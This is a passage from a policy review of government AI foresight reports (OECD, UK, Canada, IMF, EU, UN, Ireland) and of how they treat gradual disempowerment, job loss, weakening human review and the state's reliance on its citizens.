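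In the Progress Stalls scenario, AI manages some university-level mathematics but struggles with novel problems. The proofs of autumn 2026 already exceed that level. Hobbs and colleagues also reported that AI solved 2 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025. By September 2026 models had reached 94 per cent, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

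One reason the authors gave for a possible stall was that larger training runs might bring smaller gains. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR used OpenAI's records to study how well the company's base models predict unseen text. The models' errors had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Hobbs and colleagues warned that better prediction might not bring equally useful abilities, but these data show no sign of a plateau.

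The physical part of the scenario remains more accurate. Even in Progress Stalls, robots can handle simple tasks in controlled surroundings, which would include a car factory. AI progress could still stall in 2027, but the plateau would be far above the one in the paper, so a department that wants a cautious scenario should start from today's systems.

In the Progress Stalls scenario, Hobbs and colleagues assume that organisations keep adopting existing AI and building new products with it even after the technology stops improving. A bank, for example, could spend ten years replacing its trainees with software that never gets better. The scenario would therefore be a good way to separate the effects of slow adoption from those of new technology, but Hobbs and colleagues do not explore how such changes would affect an organisation like the bank.

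### Capabilities first, society later

The OECD presents the four scenarios as a baseline for analysing the potential effects of AI. Describing capabilities before analysing effects makes sense because experts on robots are rarely experts on pensions, and a paper that covered both might do neither well. A shared account of capabilities also lets education and health ministries test different policies without arguing about what AI can do. At the November 2024 meeting, members discussed keeping reports on the science of advanced AI separate from reports on policy.

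But AI capabilities alone do not determine what happens to people. GO-Science described both a boom and a slump in scenarios with nearly identical AI. An official who has only the OECD's Progress Continues scenario cannot tell which to expect. A ministry could explore the possibilities by taking one OECD scenario, keeping its AI constant, and writing two or three versions with different assumptions about employers, laws and ownership.

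The paper's scenarios also assume that people do less as AI improves, until they hardly need to give instructions at all. Yet the interviewed experts pointed out that the amount of human involvement is "a design choice as well as a technical consideration". A court, for example, could require a judge to decide every case even if AI could do it faster. One of the main questions about gradual disempowerment is whether the court would keep that requirement once its backlog grew and other courts dropped theirs. Hobbs and colleagues partly answer this question by describing how much AI typically relies on people in each scenario, although their paper is meant to be about technology.

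The scenarios treat society mainly as an influence on AI. Public caution, regulation or a fall in investment could slow progress, and rapid adoption could speed it up. The paper mentions that technology might advance faster than institutions adapt, but does not describe what that would be like. If AI puts many people out of work and they vote for strict limits on data centres, their reaction changes the path of AI. Analysts who fix a capability trajectory first and add the social effects afterwards will miss this feedback.

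The largest practical problem is that capability scenarios go out of date quickly. The paper used evidence up to October 2025, and by the time it came out four months later, one of its four scenarios was already doubtful. If a team then spent a year studying the effects on schools, its findings would describe how schools respond to outdated AI. Studying capabilities and social effects at the same time would be harder to organise, but the social research would start from a more current baseline.

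The division of labour would work better if the OECD described society between 2025 and 2030 in as much detail as it describes AI. The extrapolation gives a task length for any month, a more explicit capability trajectory than any in the British, American or European reports. An analyst could place social indicators beside it, such as the number of trainee accountants or the share of benefit decisions reviewed by an official. The comparison would show whether social change follows new capabilities by one year or by ten, which none of these reports has established.

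### Documented uses

The OECD used the Expert Group's earlier scenarios as a key input to a 2024 meeting on the future of AI governance held by its Global Strategy Group, a forum for senior officials from member countries. This is better evidence of use than there is for most foresight reports, because an identifiable group of officials discussed the material. It does not show that any of them changed a policy afterwards.

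According to the OECD, the trajectories paper contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI that grew out of the Bletchley summit. Hobbs and colleagues, in turn, thank the report's writing team for discussions and input. Their nine interviewees included Yoshua Bengio, who had presented a draft of the report's first edition to the Expert Group in 2024.

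Several people and organisations appear in more than one of these exercises. Stuart Russell co-chairs the group that reviewed the scenarios and was also interviewed. Sandbrink's employer, the AI Security Institute, worked with GO-Science on the British scenarios of 2026. Officials should therefore not count the British and OECD scenarios as two independent opinions when they agree about the likely range of AI capabilities.

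## Canada's scenarios of everyday life with AI

In February 2026, the same month the OECD published its capability scenarios, Canada's federal foresight centre, Policy Horizons Canada, published *Foresight on AI: Scenarios for an AI-enabled World*. The report presents four scenarios that start from daily life and includes no trajectory for AI capabilities. It explores what it might be like to raise a child, rent a flat, go on a date or keep a job when AI systems are involved in all of these.

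Policy Horizons Canada's mandate is to strengthen government decisions by getting officials to think about the future. It has published foresight studies since 2011, and its *Policy Horizons work* lists AI as one of four current subjects, alongside the economy, society and governance. Like its British counterpart, the centre offers no specific policy guidance, and it does not necessarily speak for the government.

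### From twenty insights to four scenarios

*Foresight on AI*, the first publication from Policy Horizons Canada's AI project, came out in February 2025. It contains ten "insights" about factors that could shape the technology and its use. The centre reviewed research, consulted officials and talked at length with AI experts. Each insight describes the situation today, some possible futures and their implications.

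Policy Horizons Canada's *AI agents could act as a personal assistant with minimal guidance* (2025), one of ten later insights, describes how agents could take over everyday tasks. Today's voice assistants do little more than report the weather and find local businesses. In future, someone who wanted to have dinner with a friend could leave the arrangements to an agent, which would compare calendars with the friend's agent, book the restaurant and order a car. Brokers, salespeople and caseworkers might lose their jobs. If an agent ordered bandages instead of calling an ambulance, it might be hard to establish who was responsible. People might also develop new norms about when it is acceptable to let an agent speak for them.

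Several of the first ten insights concern slow changes in ordinary life, such as the collection of data about children and the spread of smart environments that people find hard to opt out of. In two insights, the centre is unusually sceptical about the technology. It thinks developers may never eliminate bias, partly because people disagree about what is fair, and that predictions of human behaviour may never become good enough to justify their costs.

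The insight on trust has the best evidence of a change already under way. Canadians' trust in AI fell by 6 per cent between 2018 and 2024, yet the share of Canadians using AI rose from 25 to 30 per cent in about a year. The centre adds that adoption can feel forced. Rising use is therefore weak evidence that people have agreed to it. GO-Science's first scenarios could not easily represent this situation, because they placed heavy use and public consultation at the same end of one axis.

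The 2026 report "synthesizes 20 insights", but the centre does not explain how it turned them into four scenarios. It published no critical uncertainties, scores or rejected alternatives. It thanks its staff and several groups of senior officials but names none of the AI experts, so readers cannot check their backgrounds as they can for GO-Science's advisers. The matches between insights and scenarios in the last column below are inferences based on subject.

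| Scenario | Daily life | Likely sources among the insights |
|---|---|---|
| AI everywhere all at once | AI systems in streets, schools and homes constantly make decisions about people | Smart environments, privacy, children's data, brain data, energy use |
| Wired for connection | Personal agents and robots give advice, arrange meetings and become companions | Relationships, AI agents |
| Algorithms in the shadows | Institutions rely on faulty AI, and people struggle to correct its mistakes | Trust, bias, predicting behaviour, bad data |
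| Automation's ripples and riptides | Most jobs survive in some form, but wages come under pressure | AI agents, robots |

Some of the later insights reappear in the scenarios. In *AI could delay the green transition* (2025), Policy Horizons Canada expects demand for energy and water to grow, and suggests that Canada could attract greener data centres. Both points return in the scenario "AI everywhere all at once", which also describes new services that use data gathered directly from the human mind, a subject of the organization's *AI and neurotechnology* (2025).

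All four scenarios contain a great deal of AI, and most of what they describe could happen in the same city in the same week. They differ in emphasis, and somewhat in how well the AI works, so they are poorly suited to stress-testing policies. An official could use them to test how a privacy law would perform in a country with cameras in every classroom, but not in one where parents had kept the cameras out.

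### Invented objects

The centre fills its scenarios with invented objects, such as comics, short stories, a letter and a warning sign. The letter and a picture of a train station have dates in early 2035. Foresight teams use such objects to make a future concrete. Most readers will accept with little thought that privacy could decline, but the designer of an imaginary school website has to decide what the school measures, who sees the results and which buttons they can press.

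The website is a parent's dashboard at an invented junior high school, where more than 20 cameras and sensors monitor each classroom and its desks. One parent learns that their 11-year-old son has just taken his third bathroom break of the day, which lasted 14 minutes, and fidgets 32.7 per cent more than his classmates. The system has sent 278 requests for follow-up, of which only 12 are complete. The monitoring continues even though whoever should be dealing with the requests has evidently stopped trying.

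The dashboard links fidgeting to poor grades and offers remedies, and the caption is about what would happen if AI could predict a child's success. The centre had warned in its insight on prediction that many such predictions are wrong and can have dire consequences, but the scenario omits this warning. An official who read only the scenario might worry about the boy's privacy and assume that the analysis was sound.

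A comic about renting a flat is the best example of a harm that no single event caused. A woman tells a friend that she has applied for 22 flats and received instant rejections, despite good credit, a good job and a record of paying on time. Her landlord uses a program called Landlord AI, which shares tenants' data with other landlords. At 12.04 one night, its camera recorded an "Unknown Male" at a flat door, and the program deducted 10 points. He was probably her brother, who looks after her son when she works nights. The program also detected a ball and a doll by a patio door, flagged an unauthorized occupant and deducted another 25 points.

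Nobody in the comic decides to shut her out of the housing market. The software company presumably chose the point values, her landlord allowed data sharing, and other landlords let the program screen applicants. Each could give a sensible reason, such as avoiding tenants who sublet.

Landlords can press an "Override" button, but they have little reason to when they have never met the applicant. The woman has good reason to object, but she has heard only that landlords use "some kind of system". She guesses correctly that it counts her brother's visits against her. She also wonders whether her son plays too loudly, but the program has marked her as quiet, so quieting him would not help. If she took her landlord to the tenancy board, Landlord AI could handle the landlord's side of the dispute.

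The landlords may no longer notice that they are all relying on the same judgement. If 22 landlords assessed her independently, and each wrongly rejected four out of five good applicants, the chance that all 22 would reject her would be 0.8²², or about 0.7 per cent. When they share one record, a single mistake can lead all 22 to reject her.

The comic doesn't explain how the city reached this point, but the change could plausibly have been gradual. Landlords might install cameras in 2027 after a series of parcel thefts, and insurers might offer discounts for monitored buildings in 2029. The program might start sharing records between landlords in 2031 and screen applicants by default two years later. In its insight on smart environments, Policy Horizons Canada (2025) suggested that insurers might encourage or even require AI monitoring. In this sequence, a regulator could have acted most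 easily in 2031, before thousands of landlords depended on the shared records.

A fictional letter from a car insurer, dated 14 January 2035, describes how the company set premiums between 2025 and 2033 using customers' biometric data, social relationships and journeys made without a car. After a class action, the insurer tells a customer in Medicine Hat, Alberta, that it will refund $8,634.74, delete the data and submit to outside audits. The overcharge comes to roughly $1,000 a year, which a customer could easily attribute to rising prices.

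The letter shows courts and privacy regulators still working, although they take most of a decade. Jedlička finds this kind of correction missing from accounts of gradual change. The letter fits awkwardly into Algorithms in the shadows, where accountability for harm is "elusive". The two cases may differ because an insurer's customers can add up their losses and sue together, while a rejected tenant does not know there are grounds to sue.

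Such objects do not show how common a problem is. The comic would look the same whether the program misjudged one tenant in ten or one in a hundred thousand, but a housing ministry would need quite different policies for the two cases. It is also much easier to depict harm to a recognisable person this way than a slow loss of influence by a whole electorate.

### When the agents work well

Most of the objects in "Algorithms in the shadows" show AI making mistakes. In "Wired for connection", people mostly get what they want from AI. They trust their agents to judge whom they should see and when, and to make sense of the world for them. Some come to prefer AI companions to people, and they are not necessarily lonely.

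In one story, Daphne walks up to a man named Thomas in a pub. He is startled that she did not have an agent introduce them. They talk and laugh until he goes to the restroom and does not return. She then receives a message sent on his behalf, saying he doubts she can contribute to a healthy relationship because she refuses to use an agent for self-improvement.

The earlier insight on AI agents raised the question of when it would be acceptable to let an agent speak for someone. By the time of the story, the norm has reversed, and it is rude to speak for oneself. Daphne is formally free to live without an agent, but she loses dates and perhaps friends by doing so. The story also leaves open whether Thomas formed his own opinion of her or accepted the software's, and he might not know himself.

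This scenario nearly passes the hardest of the four tests, because people lose influence over their own lives while their AI works as intended. The centre expects listening and empathy to weaken if agents handle people's social lives, and language to become simpler and more uniform. It also notes that people could trust AI companions more than their families, which would give private companies new power. But it sees benefits too, as agents could report abuse, help people who face language barriers and relieve some people's loneliness.

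People in the scenario also adapt. When Mika tells her new wife, Robin, that she has been in a relationship with an AI for three years, the couple see a counsellor who specialises in such cases. They agree that the AI will help with daily tasks but make no major decisions alone. The rule is sensible, but many daily tasks can add up to a major decision. If the AI always chose which friends to invite, for example, after a few years it would have greatly influenced whom the couple knew.

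The centre does not discuss how this loss of influence could extend to politics. Its insight on AI agents suggests that they could make it easier for people to contribute to government consultations by automating their participation. Suppose a ministry that used to get 2,000 replies to a consultation gets 400,000, nearly all written by agents. More citizens have technically taken part, but the ministry can no longer tell who cared enough to write, and it will probably use AI to summarise the replies. AI would then be both writing the replies and reading them, though citizens and the ministry could each reasonably claim that people were still in charge.

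### Causes without a timeline

These scenarios are mainly about social life, so computer chips and rivalry between states do not crowd out delegation, privacy and relationships. This focus also helps keep the scenarios from going out of date. The OECD's lowest capability scenario was already too low when it was published, whereas the flat-hunting comic assumes little more than cameras, a points system and shared data.

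The centre does explain some causes. Businesses adopt AI too early because they fear losing an advantage to competitors, then keep faulty systems because they have already paid for them. AI trained on biased data influences its users, who perpetuate the bias. Bad experiences with an AI system reduce trust in the institution that uses it. But the centre presents most of these explanations as separate bullet points, sorted by policy area, and does not connect them into a sequence.

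For example, a reader could connect the points about early adoption and sunk costs to the one about trust. A benefits office might buy a system too soon, keep it despite its errors and lose the public's confidence. Claimants would then appeal more often, and the office would buy more AI to handle the appeals. The scenarios do not connect these steps or give a timescale for them.

The scenarios also lack indicators. An official in 2029 who wanted to know whether Canada was heading for "Algorithms in the shadows" would have to invent some, such as the share of rejected tenants who receive a reason, or how often landlords override the software. Without such measures, the scenarios can prompt a good discussion, but a department cannot use them to judge when it is running out of time to act.

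### Work, income and the state

In Automation's ripples and riptides, AI takes over much of the interesting work, and people check the results. AI agents manage teams and assign tasks. Businesses adopt AI, abandon it after failures and adopt it again. In one comic, a manager asks a woman she laid off to come back because the new AI system is a mess. She declines because AI has made her own business idea viable.

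A second comic shows a man still reviewing cases at nearly midnight because the company's AI keeps making mistakes. He finds the work important but boring, and he cannot keep up with people who expect everything to be as fast as AI. The centre notes that when a person must check a system's output, the system is only as fast as that person.

The comic hints at how such checking could weaken over time. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 decisions a day, and a careful reviewer, spending nearly ten minutes on each, can check about 50 in an eight-hour day. The company would need 20 reviewers to check them all. If it keeps only one and still wants every decision the same day, that reviewer has less than 30 seconds for each. The centre describes the boredom and the pressure but not this next step, in which people still formally approve every decision without influencing the process.

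The oversight jobs also depend on the AI continuing to make mistakes that people can find. Policy Horizons Canada expected better reasoning and fewer factual errors in *AI could become more reliable and transparent* (2025), though perhaps not enough to overcome bad data. If AI improves that much, many of the reviewers in the scenario would lose their jobs too.

In a fictional news item that illustrates dependence well, a faulty software update stops more than a million robots around the world. The robots come from dozens of manufacturers, but all use spatial models from one company, so a hospital that had bought from two makers as a precaution could still have lost the use of both sets. Human workers keep services going, with difficulty. A version about gradual change would explore whether they could still do so after another ten years without practice.

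The scenario covers income in less detail. AI and robots undercut wages and make jobs harder to find, while new firms grow without hiring. The centre does not say how far wages fall, who owns the robots or how people without work support themselves. It also does not mention taxes, pensions or unemployment benefits among the implications. If a company that would once have employed 40 people has two founders and a set of AI agents, the government has to raise revenue from the founders' profits or another source instead of employees' wages. GO-Science's Transformation Economy, by contrast, does include falling tax receipts.

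The state's declining reliance on its citizens is therefore missing. This scenario covers half of the argument, workers' loss of bargaining power, and Algorithms in the shadows covers part of the other half, the "important political influence" of technology companies. Because the centre put these developments in separate futures, neither scenario addresses whether people who are no longer needed at work could still restrain those companies through politics.

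### The check against Canada's AI strategy

There is little evidence that the Canadian government has used this work. A steering committee of deputy ministers, the most senior civil servants, guided the centre, so senior officials at least knew of the project. *AI Safety, Cybersecurity, and Open Scholarship* (Amell, 2025) discusses the first ten insights for researchers interested in open scholarship, so people outside government have read them. No department appears to have published a test of a policy against the four scenarios.

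The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, has used different AI scenarios. According to the AI Governance Tracker, it co-hosted a workshop on AI and national security with a research institute. This shows interest in scenarios at the centre of government, but it is not evidence that anyone there used the scenarios about daily life.

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the 2026 strategy from the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), does not mention Policy Horizons, its insights or its scenarios. It is the obvious place to look for their influence, but it credits only a public consultation and a 28-member task force. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, more than 11,000 Canadians took part in the consultation in October 2025. The first ten insights had come out eight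 months earlier, so some participants may have read them.

The strategy and the foresight work share many concerns. The government promises to protect children's data and to stop companies using personal information for "surveillance pricing", which is close to what the fictional insurer did. It also promises to keep people involved in meaningful government decisions and to track AI's effects on society and work. These subjects were common in Canadian debate by 2026, so the overlap is weak evidence that the foresight work influenced the strategy.

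The two differ considerably on adoption. ISED wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034, and all post-secondary students to have access to AI agents. It regards trust mainly as a condition for adoption. The strategy also says that individuals should decide when and how AI belongs in their daily lives, but it sets no target for how many people can still get a flat, a loan or a school place without AI.

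The government could easily have tested the strategy against the scenarios, since the strategy's adoption target falls only a year before the date on the insurance letter. Officials could have asked what students would stop learning to do if everyone had an agent, or who would notice if a business used AI badly for eight years. They could also have checked the "human-in-the-loop" promise against the comic about renting. The woman in the comic would still have nowhere to live, even though Landlord AI arguably meets that standard because it has an override button.

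## Which gradual changes the reports show and which they miss

Canada's foresight centre built its scenarios around relationships and everyday decisions but left out public finances. The other bodies chose different topics. The table below compares how they treat the seven dynamics that recur in writing on gradual disempowerment.

A driver is a change that distinguishes a report's scenarios from one another or, in a report without scenarios, explains other changes. An effect is a change described as the result of something else. A mention is a brief remark or an unlikely extra, such as the British wildcards.

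| Report | Labour displacement | Concentration of wealth and power | Delegation of decisions | Dependence and loss of skill | Trust and shared information | Personal relationships | State's reliance on citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 set | Effect | Driver | Effect | Effect | Effect | Mention | Mention |
| UK, 2026 set | Driver | Driver | Driver | Effect | Effect | Effect | Effect |
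| US, *Global Trends 2040* | Effect | Mention | Mention | Absent | Driver | Absent | Absent |
| EU, Resilience 2.0 | Effect | Driver | Absent | Mention | Effect | Mention | Mention |
| EU, research scenarios | Mention | Effect | Effect | Absent | Effect | Absent | Absent |
| OECD, ten priority risks | Mention | Driver | Mention | Absent | Effect | Absent | Absent |
| Canada, 2026 scenarios | Driver | Mention | Driver | Effect | Effect | Driver | Absent |

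Some of these grades are debatable. Delegation counts as a driver in the 2026 British set only because that set's adoption axis includes how much freedom people give AI systems. The row on the EU research scenarios is based on Cuhls's description of them. The OECD's four capability scenarios have no row because they leave most effects on society to later work.

All the bodies reviewed here cover jobs, concentrated power and trust in some form. Governments had labour ministries, competition authorities and opinion surveys for these subjects long before they worried about AI. No ministry is responsible for whether accountants can still work without software or whether the state still needs its citizens, and the columns for those two subjects contain no drivers.

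Only Canada's foresight work treats personal relationships as a driver, although the public might well have given them more weight. *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026), a report by Ireland's National Economic and Social Council (NESC), cites an international survey in which 67 per cent of Irish respondents named the loss of human interaction and connection as a risk of AI, more than named any other risk. Members of the public who discussed the first British scenarios had raised the same worry.

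### Starting with AI and stopping at 2030

GO-Science made AI capability one of its main axes, and the OECD described capability first. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it makes social change look like a response to technology, and the habits and institutions that set the pace of that change get less attention.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did the opposite at a December 2025 workshop, where about 30 of its staff and 15 outside experts worked through two scenarios. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which do not represent the IMF's official views. In both scenarios, AI can do most cognitive and physical work by the early 2030s, which matches the timetable of the heads of AI companies and is much faster than most economists assume. The scenarios differ only in how quickly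 societies adopt the technology.

In Baseline Diffusion, licensing rules, job protection, mandatory human supervision and public hostility slow adoption. Runaway Diffusion has few such obstacles, and employers come to regard human workers as optional. The British set of 2026 has no scenario like Baseline Diffusion, which combines very capable AI with slow adoption.

The participants expected slow adoption to divide the generations. Older workers would keep their jobs because licences, unions and politicians protect them. Younger workers would be more likely to lose theirs, and some people would stop looking for work. The protected group would shrink every year as its members retired, so the resistance that slowed adoption could weaken.

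The workshop also discussed research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that shows a weakness in any scale running from helping workers to replacing them. Satellite navigation replaced taxi drivers' expert knowledge of the streets. More people could then do the job, so employment rose while wages stagnated or fell. This would look harmless on GO-Science's displacement axis because the number of drivers went up. But each driver became easier to replace, which makes a strike by drivers less of a threat.

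GO-Science and the OECD also looked no further than 2030. A near date has advantages, because AI forecasts get worse quickly beyond a few years and a busy department is less likely to ignore 2030 than 2045. But many social changes will have hardly begun by 2030.

Suppose careers in a profession last 40 years, its members are evenly spread by age, and firms stop hiring trainees in 2028. Each year, one-fortieth of the 2028 workforce retires. In 2030 the profession still has 95 per cent of its people, and a scenario writer could fairly report that AI supports experienced staff. It has 70 per cent in 2040 and half in 2048, when everyone left has at least 20 years' experience. A government that wanted to rebuild the profession would then need willing trainees and enough experts with time to teach them.

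NESC expects adoption to take decades if AI follows the path of earlier general-purpose technologies. AI has improved much faster than those technologies did, but a hospital still has to change its contracts, training and habits before it can use a better system.

Longer horizons have not solved the problem so far. The National Intelligence Council and the European Commission looked ahead to 2040 but treated AI as one subject among many. GO-Science added an outlook to 2040 to its second set of scenarios, and this outlook contains its clearest warning about disempowerment. But the outlook is much less detailed than the scenarios, and it gives departments no scores or contrasting futures for 2040.

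### Leaving out the government's own policy

GO-Science left new AI policy out of its scenarios so that officials could test policies against them. If a scenario already contained a large retraining programme, nobody could tell how much good another one would do. Leaving policy out also means officials don't have to guess what a future minister will decide.

But this treats policy as coming from outside society. A policy survives because people defend it, and the changes in the scenario may weaken those people. Suppose a government offers displaced clerks two years of paid retraining after a campaign by a union with 200,000 members. Firms keep automating, and five years later the union has 60,000 members. The finance ministry proposes cutting the scheme to one year, and the union can no longer stop it. More clerks then take the first job they can find, often in firms without a union, which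 makes the next cut easier.

An official who tested the two-year scheme against Transformation Economy would probably have found it useful, but the test would not have shown the danger, because nobody in the exercise can cut the scheme.

The IMF workshop addressed part of this problem by holding two sessions. In the first, "Status Quo", participants assumed that governments changed nothing. In the second, "Governments Respond", they added the measures they considered likely or important. Any foresight team could do the same, but it should list likely measures separately from important ones. Governments may be unlikely to take the most important measures, and readers couldn't see this from a combined list.

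According to Barhoumi and colleagues, the main limit on governments in these scenarios is state capacity, the ability to collect taxes, deliver benefits, supervise banks and manage data. They also discuss public trust and political resistance, but they do not ask whether a government would still want to help people whose work and taxes it no longer needed. A third session could assume that the government no longer needs people's work and taxes, and remove the measures that only a strong public could obtain.

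### Contrasting end states

Governments write several scenarios mainly to test policies against contrasting futures. A slow change that experts expect in every future does not add contrast, so it can get less attention because it is more certain. For roughly this reason, GO-Science put the spread of machine learning through health care and banking in the background of its first set of scenarios.

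Contrasting scenarios can also separate changes that would happen together, as the Canadian scenarios do with workers' loss of bargaining power and the political influence of technology companies. A department that tests its plans against one scenario at a time will not see how the two combine. But scenarios that overlap as much as Canada's are a weak test of a plan. One solution would be to describe the changes common to all the scenarios in a short account, written as carefully as the scenarios, and to test every policy against it.

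Most scenario writers describe the final year in much more detail than how society got there, because busy officials want short texts and a dated path can look like a prediction and go wrong within months. The National Intelligence Council showed that a short history of each future is possible, but even its dates for slow changes were rough.

NESC uses social media to explain the harm that can result when foresight describes a future but not the path to it. Policymakers first regarded the platforms as neutral intermediaries. By the time they understood the effects on markets, behaviour and democracy, the business models were established and users found it hard to leave, so regulators had to manage a situation they could have shaped earlier. An official in 2008 with a perfect description of social media in 2020 would have known what to fear, but not how many years remained before the platforms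 became hard to change.

Writers who distrust dates could give the order of events instead. In office work, for example, firms might first stop hiring trainees, then pay remaining staff less, then find that nobody can check the software. Income tax receipts might fall only after that. The order could also be wrong, but officials could check it as events unfolded and use it to see which change to watch for next.

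### Whether official foresight neglects gradual disempowerment

The British summit paper of 2023 raised the idea, and GO-Science's second set warns of it explicitly. But officials have described parts of the process in different places and rarely connected them.

Several reports come close to describing a future in which AI works as intended and people still lose influence, which is the hardest test for a foresight report. They differ in whose influence is lost and how much they say about it.

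- Policy Horizons Canada gives it one scenario in four. In Wired for connection, people lose influence over their friendships and private lives, but the centre does not follow this into politics.
- GO-Science devotes one scenario in each set to job losses with fairly safe AI. In the newer one, Transformation Economy, the loss of influence over decisions gets a brief passage, and the warning in the outlook gets one sentence.
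- One of the five EU research scenarios has Europeans using services that large companies or the AI itself control. Cuhls does not present this as a loss.
- The European Commission and the National Intelligence Council describe AI that does what its operator wants while other people lose influence. In their examples, somebody takes that influence deliberately.
- None of the OECD's ten priority risks covers an unintended loss of this kind.

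No official set of scenarios includes one that traces the loss from work to public revenue and then to elections. A department would have to notice this gap before it could assemble such a scenario from the British and Canadian material.

The IMF workshop covered public revenue most fully. As wages shrink, governments collect less income tax just as more people need support. Higher company taxes would replace only part of the lost revenue, because capital can move abroad and countries compete to attract it. Countries that mainly import AI services would struggle most. Barhoumi and colleagues therefore suggest taxing economic rents (the unusually high profits that come from a dominant position) and strengthening taxes on individuals' income from capital. They also want benefits that do not depend on having a job. In extreme cases, governments might consider a universal basic income, a regular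 payment to everyone.

These measures would protect people from poverty, but they would also make a country more like an oil state, which does not need its citizens' taxes. People without wages would still need the payments, but somebody should ask what would make a government continue them in a bad year. Barhoumi and colleagues mention workers' weaker bargaining power as one reason interest rates might become a less effective tool. They also suggest unions and sectoral bargaining as a way for workers to take part in decisions, although the same automation could weaken the unions.

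The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) omits the same link. The panel's 40 members assess evidence rather than write contrasting scenarios. They warn that a shift of income from labour to a few owners of capital could cause budget problems in countries that tax labour. In the next item on the same list, they warn that concentrated AI could threaten democracy and let companies capture their regulators. They do not say that the budget problem could worsen the democratic one by making governments less dependent on their voters.

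The panel also discusses trust, using the term "epistemic erosion" for the gradual weakening of people's shared ability to tell truth from falsehood. It describes a "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain because anyone can dismiss a real recording as fake. A third problem is synthetic consensus, in which AI-generated messages imitate broad public agreement. A government might then follow an opinion that hardly anyone holds, or ignore a real majority because it suspects the messages are AI-generated. Both errors would reduce citizens' influence even if their right to vote didn't change.

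NESC says the most about citizens. Its members come from trade unions, employers, farming organisations, community groups, environmental groups and the civil service, among others. The council wants the public to debate which limits AI should never cross, and it warns governments against consultations that only appear to give people a say. It also points out that private companies currently decide which values their AI systems follow, including systems that may deliver public services.

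The Irish council also explains well why human review fails. People tend to trust a machine's answer, their attention fades over a long shift, and they feel less responsible when a computer is involved. Employers may also give them too little time or training. A law that requires a person to approve each decision therefore does little by itself to stop decisions passing to AI. The United Nations panel adds that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement. Without one, a government could promise oversight for ten years and not know whether it was happening.

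NESC used the OECD's four capability scenarios and did not write its own scenarios of social change. It recommends public deliberation but does not examine a future in which ministers hold the debates and then ignore the results.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, treats human agency as a theme in its five AI scenarios. A government team could do something similar with little extra work by adding a paragraph to each scenario on who can refuse an AI system's decision, who can reverse it and what they would lose by doing so. GO-Science would then have had to say whether workers in its favourable scenario, Augmented Growth, could still correct the AI they were supervising after their skills had faded, and the scenario might have looked less favourable as a result.

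### The case for statistics and economic models

An economist might argue that slow change should be studied with data and models rather than in foresight reports. On this view, a yearly count of trainees is better evidence than a story about 2030, and models can estimate how slow changes add up. GO-Science accepted part of this argument when it left some questions about automation and growth to other government bodies. Barhoumi and colleagues likewise want governments to track AI adoption, market concentration and job exposure in near real time, so that they can tell whether AI is spreading gradually or rapidly.

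The reply is convincing about timing, which the scenarios handle worst. Regular figures would also show when a scenario had gone wrong, and they let statisticians compare countries. The United Nations panel reports that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The contrast suggests that institutions matter a great deal, though the two studies did not measure exactly the same thing.

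But a trend can be misleading for years. The IMF workshop discussed a model by Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu in which AI takes over work that people can do remotely, and displaced workers move into jobs that must be done in person. Wages may rise at first because productivity rises, but they can fall later, when many more people share the same buildings and equipment. A ministry that tracked average wages would see them rise before they fell, and by then AI would have taken over much of the remote work.

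Observers can misjudge skills in the same way if they track only practice scores. The panel describes a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. While practising mathematics, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than students without AI, and those with an AI tutor designed to give hints and lead them through the steps did 127 per cent better. When the researchers later assessed what the students had learned, the group with the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the tutor's safeguards reduced the harm.

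That experiment measured learning over a short period, so it cannot show what happens to a profession whose members have used AI since childhood. The panel acknowledges this problem for AI's effects on society generally, writing that existing evidence "captures snapshots" but "not the cumulative trajectory". It also describes an evidence dilemma, in which governments that wait for proof may get it too late to act. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. Repeating the same measurements every year after that would help show cumulative change.

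Economic models have a different gap. They can estimate how far labour's share of income would fall, but the forecasts the panel reviews cover output, productivity and wages. Economists could add a government whose spending depends on voters' bargaining power, but they would first need a reason to include it and some idea of how it might behave, both of which a scenario could supply.

NESC recommends combining foresight with continuous monitoring, which seems the best approach. A health ministry could write a scenario in which hospitals rely on AI to read scans, and use the scenario to work out how many radiologists must still be able to read scans unaided. If the answer were 2,000, the ministry could count the radiologists with that skill every year and calculate when retirements would take the number below 2,000. Because a new radiologist takes years to train, the ministry would have to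 act well before then.

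## Whether foresight reports change policy

Officials can use a foresight report in three ways. Direct use changes a decision. Conceptual use changes how officials think about a subject, perhaps long before they decide anything. Symbolic use justifies a decision they have already made.

A ministry that plans to let AI assess disability benefit claims could use a foresight scenario directly, conceptually or symbolically. The use is direct if officials test the plan against the scenario and then require 200 staff to keep assessing claims by hand. It is conceptual if the plan goes ahead unchanged, but one of the officials later moves to the tax office and asks who there could still check returns without software. It is symbolic if the ministry signs the contract in March and quotes the scenario in June to show that it has thought ahead.

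Counting citations is a poor way to measure a foresight report's influence, because symbolic use tends to be the most visible. Outsiders can see direct use only if someone keeps the earlier draft of the policy. A good scenario test may also have no visible effect, because the policy held up in every scenario and was left unchanged.

### Why influence is hard to trace

The broadest comparison of national foresight systems is *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), which GO-Science commissioned from the School of International Futures, a British organisation that advises governments on foresight. The School studied eight countries through published research and interviews, and held a workshop with more than 30 practitioners. It found little evidence on impact. Policymakers said they valued foresight, but the researchers found it much harder to show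 that a particular piece of work had caused a particular policy change.

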